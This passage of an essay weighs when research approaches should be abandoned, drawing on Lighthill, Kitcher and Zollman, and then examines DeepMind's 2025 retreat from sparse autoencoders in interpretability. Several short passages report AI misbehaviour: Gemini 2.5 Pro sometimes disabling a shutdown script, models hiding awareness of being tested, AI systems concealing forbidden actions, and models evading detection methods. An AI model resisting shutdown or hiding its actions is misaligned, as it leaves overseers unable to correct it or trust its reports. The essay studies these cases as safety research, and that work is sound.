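In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess AI research. He had no stake in the field. His 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, drew mainly on his reading and on what researchers told him. He made no measurements comparable to ALPAC's.

Lighthill divided the subject into three parts. He thought automation for particular industrial purposes and the use of computers to study the brain were both worthwhile. The third part, which included general-purpose robots, was supposed to connect the other two, and he judged that it had failed. He also said that no part of the field had yet had "the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must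 search as the problem gets larger.

Lighthill's objection was sound, and AI researchers were reaching a similar conclusion as they turned from general search to specialist knowledge. But he used an objection to one family of methods to argue against a whole area of research. In *What Is Science For?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar traces Lighthill's verdict to a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also shows that the research council had steered the apparently independent report from the beginning.

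The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities, chiefly Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Edinburgh's project to build a robot that could assemble objects ended. In 1983 the British government, alarmed by Japan's plans for intelligent computers, started the Alvey Programme, which spent about £350 million of public and industrial money on computing research, including expert systems. The country then had to rebuild expertise it had let decline. Alvey does not prove Lighthill wrong, since the expert systems industry soon collapsed. But the council had funded neither a small continuing effort nor a review after a few years, so it had no cheap way to notice that circumstances had changed.

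### Safeguards

Someone other than the person who started the work should decide whether to continue it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in a working organisation in 1989, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, and found conditional support for it. A later experiment on changing who is responsible had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's study. Outsiders can also fall for the sunk-cost fallacy. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as another company's project, 64% of students would still have finished it, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company. With no earlier spending, the figure was 5%. Whoever decides should therefore know what the remaining work will cost but not what the team has already spent, except where that spending makes the remaining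 work cheaper.

A judge also needs the authority to end the work. The AI agents received accurate criticism many times and used it to revise the same paper. A review that asks only for improvements will tend to lead to further revision, so the review form should include "start again with a different approach" and "stop and report what failed" as ordinary outcomes.

Researchers have to be able to afford the second of these. If the six members of the imaginary team know that their salaries will continue for a year while they do other work, they have less reason to defend the fifth version. The funder can also hold back the last part of a grant until the team has written up its null results. It can also publish a list of every project it has supported. Franco and colleagues could count the missing studies only because such a list existed.

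Judges may have interests too, so a rival laboratory that hopes for the same money is a poor choice, as is a supporter who needs the field to look healthy. Lighthill's case shows that whoever appoints a judge may steer him even when he has no stake. The funder should publish the judge's instructions and criterion along with the verdict, and let the researchers reply in public. It should also ask for separate verdicts on the current method, the programme's hard core and the wider subject, so that a failure of the method does not automatically end support for the other two.

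## How many researchers a field should keep on a doubtful approach

Researchers who judge their own work without bias can still stop at the wrong time for their field. If all of them weigh the same evidence correctly and move to the approach that looks best, nobody is left to find out whether another approach would have worked.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. An experiment shifts the odds from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against, and every rational chemist changes sides at once. Kitcher thinks a ruler who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would have preferred some of them to be slower. He also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently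 rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on the idea, which turned out to be right. Geology benefited from du Toit's persistence, even though it may have been unreasonable.

Even though a scientist can pursue a theory without accepting it, one who only wants to hold true beliefs herself has a reason to pursue whichever theory she thinks is more likely to be true. Kitcher argues that working on the less likely theory starts to look rational only when she considers what her colleagues are doing.

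### Fifty researchers and two approaches

Suppose a field has 50 researchers and two approaches to a problem, and exactly one of the approaches can work. The favourite has a 70% chance of being the right one. If n people work on the right approach, they solve the problem with probability 1 − e^(−0.1n), so each extra person helps less than the one before. With n people on the favourite, the field's chance of success is:

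0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.1n)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.1(50 − n)))

If all 50 choose the favourite, the chance is about 70%. The fiftieth person adds only 0.05 of a percentage point to it. The first person to work on the other approach would add 2.9 points, nearly sixty times as much. The field should therefore keep moving people across until one more would add the same to either side. Kitcher gives the general solution, where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two approaches' chances, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people:

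n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Here n is 29.2. With 29 researchers on the favourite and 21 on the other approach, the chance of success is about 92%. The formula also shows that if this field had nine researchers or fewer, they should all work on the favourite.

Some approaches achieve almost nothing until enough people are working on them. Kitcher represents this with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If ten people are enough to get everything an approach can give, n people get this share of it:

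(3n² − n³ ÷ 5) ÷ 100

One person gets 2.8% of the full value, two get about 10% and five get half. The size of the minority then matters in a different way:

| Researchers on the less likely approach | Field's chance of success if every extra person helps less than the last | Field's chance of success if each approach needs ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
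| 10 | 88% | 100% |
| 21 | 92% | 100% |
| 30 | 89% | 100% |

In the first case, five people achieve half the possible gain, so a minority well below the ideal size is still useful. In the second case, one person achieves almost nothing and an eleventh adds nothing.

Kitcher's calculation for rival theories supports keeping a minority in fewer cases, because it treats delay as a loss. If everyone works on one theory, the field gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the field divides and one theory overcomes its problems while the other does not, the field gains a smaller amount, u₂. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. Dividing is better when p × u₂ is greater than u₁ times the difference between the two theories' probabilities. With p at 0.8 and u₂ at three-quarters of u₁, the field should divide only if the more probable theory is less than 80% likely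 to be true.

### Credit for being first

If each of the 50 researchers picks the likelier approach, they will all work on the same one. Kitcher suggests that ambition can divide them better. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. With all 50 on the favourite, each has a 1.4% chance. The first to switch to the other approach would have a 2.9% chance, so she switches, and others follow until 39 remain on the favourite and 11 have moved. The field's chance of success is then about 89%.

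The movement stops short of the ideal 21 because people respond to their share of a group's chance of success, regardless of how much they add to it. With 39 people on the favourite, each has a 1.8% chance of winning the prize, although the last to join raised the field's chance of success by only 0.15 percentage points.

If each approach needs ten people, the prize may not draw anyone away from the favourite, because a researcher who leaves alone has a 0.8% chance of winning. If two leave together, each has a 1.6% chance, and others then gain by following until the split is 35 to 15. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move several people at once may make a field more flexible.

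Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that his argument assumes findings can be trusted, while the rule discourages researchers from repeating them. This objection is serious for a doubtful approach, because a field that abandons one because of a few null results needs somebody to check those results.

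The prize also works only if researchers have a fair idea of each approach's chances and of how many people are working on it. Kitcher admits this is an idealisation, but says scientists have a rough sense of when an approach has too many people or too few.

### How a well-informed field can drop the better option

In Kitcher's model the chances stay fixed while people work. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in 2007 in which researchers change their minds as results come in. It has four steps:

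1. Each doctor chooses between drug A, which everyone knows cures 50% of patients, and a new drug B. B really cures 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random belief about which it is.
2. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to, and revises her belief by Bayes's rule.
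4. She chooses again.

The doctors learn nothing about B by using A, so if all of them ever choose A in the same round, they will never go back to B.

Suppose five doctors out of ten favour B, each between 50% and 59% sure that it is the better drug. On average they will cure 2,505 of their 5,000 patients, but about one time in sixteen they will cure 2,450 or fewer by chance. Curing only 2,450 multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.67, which lowers a belief of 59% to 49%. If everyone sees all the results, all five give up B and the field settles on the worse drug. If the ten form a ring, in which each doctor hears only from her two neighbours, some of the five will probably have seen better results than the rest. Those doctors keep using B, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it.

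Zollman simulated groups of three to ten researchers. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option. In 2010 he showed that strong initial opinions also protect a field from unlucky early results, because people take longer to give up on an option. But when his simulated researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. A field needs what he called "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends.

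### Stomach ulcers

Zollman's historical example was the peptic ulcer. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach lining of 1,180 people. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause of ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows it poorly. Zollman argued that if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or more had doubted it, some would have kept looking for bacteria, and that the discovery was delayed by about thirty years.

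This history seems to be wrong, because researchers had largely dropped the bacterial idea before Palmer's study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the eleven years before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, whereas 145 used the word "acid" or a related term. Earlier work had blamed the wrong microbes and nobody could repeat it, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to cure patients. The search covered only English-language papers, but its result is lopsided enough to be convincing.

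Radomski and colleagues also doubt that anyone will find a replacement example. The field would have to have abandoned the better idea mainly because misleading results spread widely, not because of dogma. They point out that when more people read a result, someone is also more likely to notice a mistake in it. Ulcer research is still a good example of Kitcher's problem, because a few people might have found the bacteria decades earlier if they had kept looking with the right stain.

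### A narrow range of hard problems

In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) ran Zollman's model with a much wider range of parameter values, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage over fully connected groups fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the field grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate of 50.1%, fully connected groups found the better option in 99.12% of runs and rings found it in every run. But the connected groups took 20 rounds on average, while the rings took 1,977.

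Poor communication therefore helps only if the field is small, data are scarce and the options are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues note that it is odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They suggest that a field should instead have some people keep testing the less promising option, or agree on how much data it needs before dropping an option.

Another model they re-examined supports this. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman had simulated groups of eight in which each person sometimes tried the option she thought was worse. The ring did better when people rarely did this, and the fully connected group did better when they did it often. A field that maintains some exploration can share everything without risking that everyone abandons the same option at once.

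Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that diversity matters only for difficult problems and that preserving it slows agreement. He also reports laboratory experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups of people solve hard search problems. Recent work has mostly looked for other ways to preserve diversity. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on a field's accuracy, including its size and the strength of its members' first opinions, and found that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

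### When others copy a decision to stop

Other laboratories may follow a group that stops, even if its reasons do not apply to them. Zollman uses a game to show how this can happen. A bag contains red and blue marbles. Players take turns to draw three in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three players say red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. She knows that the first player drew at least two reds, so their two draws together contain at least as many reds as blues. The other two announcements also favour red, so she says red. Each later player reasons in the same way and says red whatever she draws, so the later draws never become public. The whole group can therefore be wrong even if the marbles they drew, taken together, pointed to the right answer.

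The same thing can happen if laboratories announce that they have stopped without publishing their results. The first decision gives the others some evidence about the approach, but the fourth laboratory may stop only because three others have. An outsider who counts four independent verdicts will then greatly overestimate the evidence against the approach. A group may also have stopped for reasons unrelated to the idea's merit, such as an expired grant.

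Publishing only the results can leave some researchers favouring the wrong theory. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated sixteen researchers choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Half of them saw how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. The other half saw that the substance gained weight, which only the oxygen theory predicted. When the researchers shared just their estimates under each theory, those watching the gas went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly the evidence supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

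In that model, people share a degree of support, which is much more informative than the decision to stop alone. A group that stops should therefore publish its results, how likely it now thinks the idea is to be right, and why it stopped. The imaginary team could write that it gives its central idea a 6% chance of being right, that all four versions used models of the same size, and that its grant has run out. Another laboratory with larger models could reasonably carry on.

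### How many to keep, and who should pay

Suppose the imaginary team belongs to a field of 50 in which the favourite approach has a 70% chance of being right, the team's idea has a 6% chance, and there is a 24% chance that neither is right. Kitcher's formula assigns 13 people to the team's idea, although they raise the field's chance of success by only about three percentage points. It assigns so many because everyone must work on one of the two approaches, and the favourite already has more people than it can use.

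Kitcher recognised that a complete account would also divide people between fields. Suppose a researcher who left this field would do work elsewhere worth half a percentage point of this field's chance of success. The field should then keep 26 people on the favourite and two on the team's idea, and release the other 22. If the team's idea needs ten people to reach its full value, the field should keep eight on it, and keeping two or three would be worse than keeping none. Two suits an approach on which people can try separate variants, and eight suits one that depends on a large shared system, so the team's plan to keep two people makes sense only for the first kind.

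These models also leave out the cost of keeping an approach going. A minority needs equipment, maintained software, students to train and colleagues competent to review its papers. Putting two people on the team's idea adds so little over having them work elsewhere that tools costing a fifth of one researcher's salary would cancel the benefit. The group of eight would justify shared costs of nearly three salaries. When the benefit of keeping a minority does not cover these costs, the field should shelve the approach. Changing fields also carries a penalty, which falls on the person who moves.

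Researchers in the minority should be compensated for working on the less likely approach. In the first example, with the best split of 29 and 21, each of them has a 1.3% chance of the prize, against 2.3% for a researcher on the favourite. Zollman calls this exploration a public good, because one person takes the risk and everyone benefits. A funder that gains whichever approach succeeds, such as a public agency or a charity, is well placed to compensate them. It can offer longer contracts or better pay for the riskier work, but should first check what others are supporting. Laboratories with different interpretability agendas, for example, already divide part of that field without a central plan.

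A funder should review the size of the minority every few years, since each null result lowers the chance of success that justified it. But a small group may still be worth keeping because it could notice when conditions change. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, show that a community learns of such changes more slowly if everyone takes the action that currently looks best. The small groups that kept working on neural networks, for example, were in a position to notice when computers became fast enough. A funder who wants this benefit should ask the group to repeat a standard test whenever data, instruments or computing improve, which takes far fewer people than a full attempt to make the approach work.

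## Interpretability research: a partial stop decided in public

In March 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would do less work on sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool in its field. Laboratories rarely explain such decisions in detail, but this team published its results and its doubts about them, and a critic posted objections underneath. Outsiders can therefore check whether the null results justified the decision.

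### Autoencoders and probes

Mechanistic interpretability began with the aim of reverse-engineering neural networks, which means working out the steps a network takes to reach an answer. Someone who could do this would not have to trust a model's own account of why it acted.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activation, and recalculates the list at every layer. Researchers first tried to interpret neurons, the units inside a layer that each produce one number. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was an image model's neuron that became active for cats' faces and also for car fronts. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction,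 a pattern spread across many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations to recover these directions. It has a large set of directions d₁ to d_m, often 32 times as many as there are numbers in the activation, and rebuilds each activation x from a few of them:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Each z says how strongly a direction is present and is never negative, and b is a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

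L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m) ]

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many directions or using them strongly, and α sets its weight. For example, the autoencoder could rebuild the activation (3, 4) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7α. It could also use the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5α, so training favours the single direction. Researchers then read the passages in which that direction is strongest and try to name it, for example "legal language". They call the named directions features. The loss does not require a direction to be meaningful to a person or used by the model.

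A linear probe is much simpler than an autoencoder. A researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and finds one weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label, while an autoencoder produces thousands of candidate features without labels.

### The hopes of 2023 and 2024

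In 2023 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small language model and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. Anthropic's raters had also scored how easy the model's neurons were to interpret, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. Within a year or so laboratories had trained autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's open Gemma models. Some researchers hoped for "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's concepts that people could search for dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, written for the public, offered the more modest hope of working out "to some limited degree" what a model was thinking.

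Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, and laboratories competed to improve this score. *EIS XIII*, a critique from around May 2024, called the research worthwhile but said Anthropic had not yet shown any practical advantage over simpler methods. Google DeepMind later criticised its own work similarly. It had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and after the first six months it had learned little about whether they could give an understandable account of any activation. Better reconstruction scores did not help, because nobody knew how small the error had to be.

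### A test against linear probes

The team then looked for a task that mattered to other people and could be described without mentioning interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, chose detecting harmful requests under unfamiliar conditions. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would have to rely on the relevant concept, and would therefore cope better when the requests changed. This was a new prediction in Lakatos's sense, since a supporter of plain probes had no reason to expect it.

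The researchers used a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. They added jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying, to some harmful requests. They made others harmless by adding an instruction, such as one to count the words in the request. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 examples, drawn mostly from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training.

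The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on unfamiliar requests. The best single feature did worse. Probes with five or more features came close to the linear probe and were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request. Their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar requests, although the team had predicted they would fall less.

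It also tested some auxiliary assumptions. Its autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, so they might have lacked features specific to conversations. Further training on conversations improved the feature probes, but not enough to match the linear probe, and varying the training method made little difference. In another experiment, a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding some of the information the task needed.

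The result is good evidence that the autoencoders were worse than the linear probe at this task. But the probe scored 0.999, so the test could at most have shown the autoencoders to be as good, not better.

The autoencoders were useful in one respect, as they revealed unintended differences between the two kinds of training request. One of the features that best separated them responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences from the data, which presumably also helped the linear probe, since it would otherwise have learned them.

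### From one null result to a change of plan

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had reached similar results at about the same time. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and found that autoencoder features rarely did better, except when the labels were badly corrupted and perhaps when data were scarce. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had a negative result for steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations), and Eoin Farrell and colleagues had one for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that linear probes were also better at detecting deception.

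Some results were positive. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni's group also saw a benefit from this pooling, but it shrank once the plain probes could also use the whole text. Adam Karvonen and colleagues succeeded with simple concepts, such as whether a text was a search pattern used by programmers. In an auditing game, researchers who did not know a model's hidden goal used features to help find it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) says that positive and negative results on classification need not conflict, because the studies used different features, classifiers and baselines.

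The DeepMind team argued from its whole set of results that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The team did not calculate anything, but Bayes's rule shows how the argument works. Suppose there was a 30% chance that sparse autoencoders would transform interpretability. Suppose too that any one test would give a null result 50% of the time if they were transformative, and 90% of the time if they were only occasionally useful. One null result lowers the 30% to 19%, and four lower it to about 4%.

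But these four results were not independent, because Kantamneni's main experiments used the same Gemma model and public set of autoencoders as DeepMind's. If there was a 50% chance that some flaw in existing autoencoders affected all four results, the null results lower the 30% only to 26%. But they lower the chance that existing autoencoders would transform the field from 15% to 1.5%.

The team's position was close to the second calculation. It thought the current method was unlikely to be a "game changer" soon, and perhaps ever, but added that fundamental flaws are very hard to tell from fixable ones. It recommended that other researchers stop trying to improve reconstruction scores and work on the known flaws. One is absorption, in which a general feature fails to appear in cases that a more specific feature covers. A new design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, had already reduced absorption.

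The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, but moved its main effort to studying what changes inside a model during further training, models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to autoencoder research if it found an especially promising direction or if others made significant progress on the main flaws. The team had shelved the research with a condition for restarting it, but the condition included no measurement or date, so the team would have to decide for itself what counted as significant.

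### What the test measured

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had misread its own experiment. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might still do no better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however well autoencoders work. He also thought that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, so the autoencoders' loss to one should reduce confidence in interpretability generally.

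Marks wanted a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which to keep and which to remove. His group had done this with a program that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features connected with gender, without needing any examples in which gender and occupation did not follow the usual pattern. Later work showed that deleting gendered words also did well on this task. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expected the method to help where no such shortcut existed.

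Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the probing test was only one factor in his decision, along with failures on other tasks and the method's known flaws. He also argued that a tool justified by its usefulness has to be useful for something people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a clear gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. The team concedes part of Marks's point in its paper, saying it had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

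Marks was probably right about the experiment, which provides little evidence about whether models contain the concepts that autoencoders look for. The team was probably also right about the decision, because a team with a limited number of people has reason to work on something other than improving autoencoders when a simple method already does the test task perfectly. Marks himself agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts should change their mind considerably.

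### Random baselines

Smith and colleagues had compared autoencoders with other methods. Other researchers compared them with autoencoders that had learned very little, or that were trained on models that had learned nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A high score therefore did not show that a feature reflected something the model had learned.

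Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and tested how many of these features each of four autoencoder designs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Yet each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which most researchers would have taken as a good sign. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none.

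The group then trained autoencoders on real models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These scored nearly as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on making targeted changes to a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

This result is a little less damaging than it sounds, because the one random baseline of the three that matched normal autoencoders for interpretability could still learn quite a lot. Its directions could move until their cosine similarity with their random starting points (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) fell to 0.8. A direction can stay within that limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

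These experiments count mainly against the auxiliary assumption that an autoencoder with good scores has found a model's real concepts. They weaken both the evidence that raised hopes in 2023 and 2024 and the null results that followed. If most autoencoders miss over 90% of the features, their failures on practical tasks are weak evidence of what a better one could do.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the DeepMind team extended its decision from one method to the field's original aim of complete reverse-engineering. It called on more of the interpretability researchers who share its goal, making very capable AI safe, to start from a specific safety problem and use whatever method works. It gave three main reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of being tested. Progress towards the original aim had disappointed the team.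 Most existing techniques struggled with the cases that now mattered, in which large models reason at length and carry out long tasks.

One cause of the disappointment was that the error in autoencoders' reconstructions showed no sign of disappearing. Another was that networks repair themselves. When a researcher disables one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the disabled part did.

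The team's examples favour simple methods. To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model appeared confused about whether to finish its mathematics problems or allow the shutdown. Once the instructions said that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and the team never had to examine its activations. In Anthropic's work on suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better than autoencoder features.

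Google DeepMind did not say that ambitious interpretability work should end. It called full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but thought that an additional researcher would usually achieve more elsewhere. It also wanted to judge the ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, a standard that supporters of that work did not accept.

### The case for the ambitious programme

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on autoencoders for GPT-4, replied within days in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gave two reasons for wanting to understand networks fully. First, he thinks full understanding would help to distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. He compares it to using a debugger, which can show a programmer at once that several of her assumptions were wrong, whereas print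 statements give her only a few clues at a time. Second, future systems will probably be very different from today's, and a fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning.

Gao disagreed that the ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. In 2022 researchers traced how a small model completes a sentence with the right person's name. The circuit, or set of parts responsible, contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. OpenAI's newer method finds circuits for behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Researchers check that a circuit is sufficient by replacing everything outside it with average values. The newer method passes a stricter version of this test, in which the averages come from all kinds of text and not only from examples of the task. Gao adds that every existing technique still scores exactly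 zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, which leaves plenty of room to improve.

Gao acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. OpenAI trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers had studied an ordinary one. He guesses that the method can be extended to existing models. His next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

One commenter on the essay doubted that the goal made sense, since no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to one question, the commenter argued, would require proof that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidated it. The commenter still wanted some people to continue, because the work may lead to tools that nobody would otherwise find. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that practical methods give models an incentive to hide what the methods detect,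 while deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about timing. Google DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five. If full reverse-engineering is possible and would take 20 years on average, with a constant rate of success, the chance of achieving it is 39% within ten years and 22% within five. A very large benefit normally justifies patience with a slow approach, but not if it may come too late to be useful. The ambitious side's best reply, suggested by one of Gao's commenters, is that AI itself may speed up the research.

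### What changed in 2026

Work on autoencoders continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new version in June that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. A more significant change came in May, when *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of a model turns an activation into a description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it. Kantamneni, whose group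 had produced one of the main null results, and Marks, who had defended autoencoders, worked on the method together.

In the autumn, Cammarata, who now works at the company Goodfire, challenged the argument for autoencoders on different grounds. He had helped to discover some of the original evidence for superposition, and he argued that he and others had misread it. When he retrained the old image model with ordinary modern improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of a large language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. If he is right, the problem that autoencoders were meant to solve mostly did not exist.

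Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given short descriptions of neurons, could tell passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and across the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model in that family still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so a person trying to follow its reasoning would have far more to read.

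Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested neurons much as DeepMind had tested autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Simple classifiers have now beaten both neurons and autoencoders at detection, which supports Marks's suggestion that the fault lay with the choice of task.

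On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, long the leading advocate of full reverse-engineering, announced a shift much like DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He mostly cites a growing need for such work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

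These reasons concern urgency, so Anthropic's move is not a second judgement of the ambitious programme's chances of success. It has a similar effect on the field, though, because it shrinks the minority that Gao hoped to preserve.

### Applying the earlier tests

The hard core of the wider programme is that a network's internal activity breaks down into parts people can understand. The main changes since 2023 look like this:

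| Year | Change, and the reason for it | New prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neurons seemed to mix concepts, so Anthropic trained autoencoders | Features will be easier to understand than neurons | True by the ratings of the time, which now look unreliable |
| 2024 | The first successes were on tiny models, so laboratories trained larger autoencoders | The method will still work on leading models | True |
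| 2024 | Reconstructions lost information, so laboratories tried new designs | None, beyond a better score | |
| 2025 | Nobody knew if features were useful, so DeepMind built probes from them | The probes will cope better with unfamiliar requests | False |
| 2025 | The autoencoders had not seen conversations, so DeepMind trained them further | None | |
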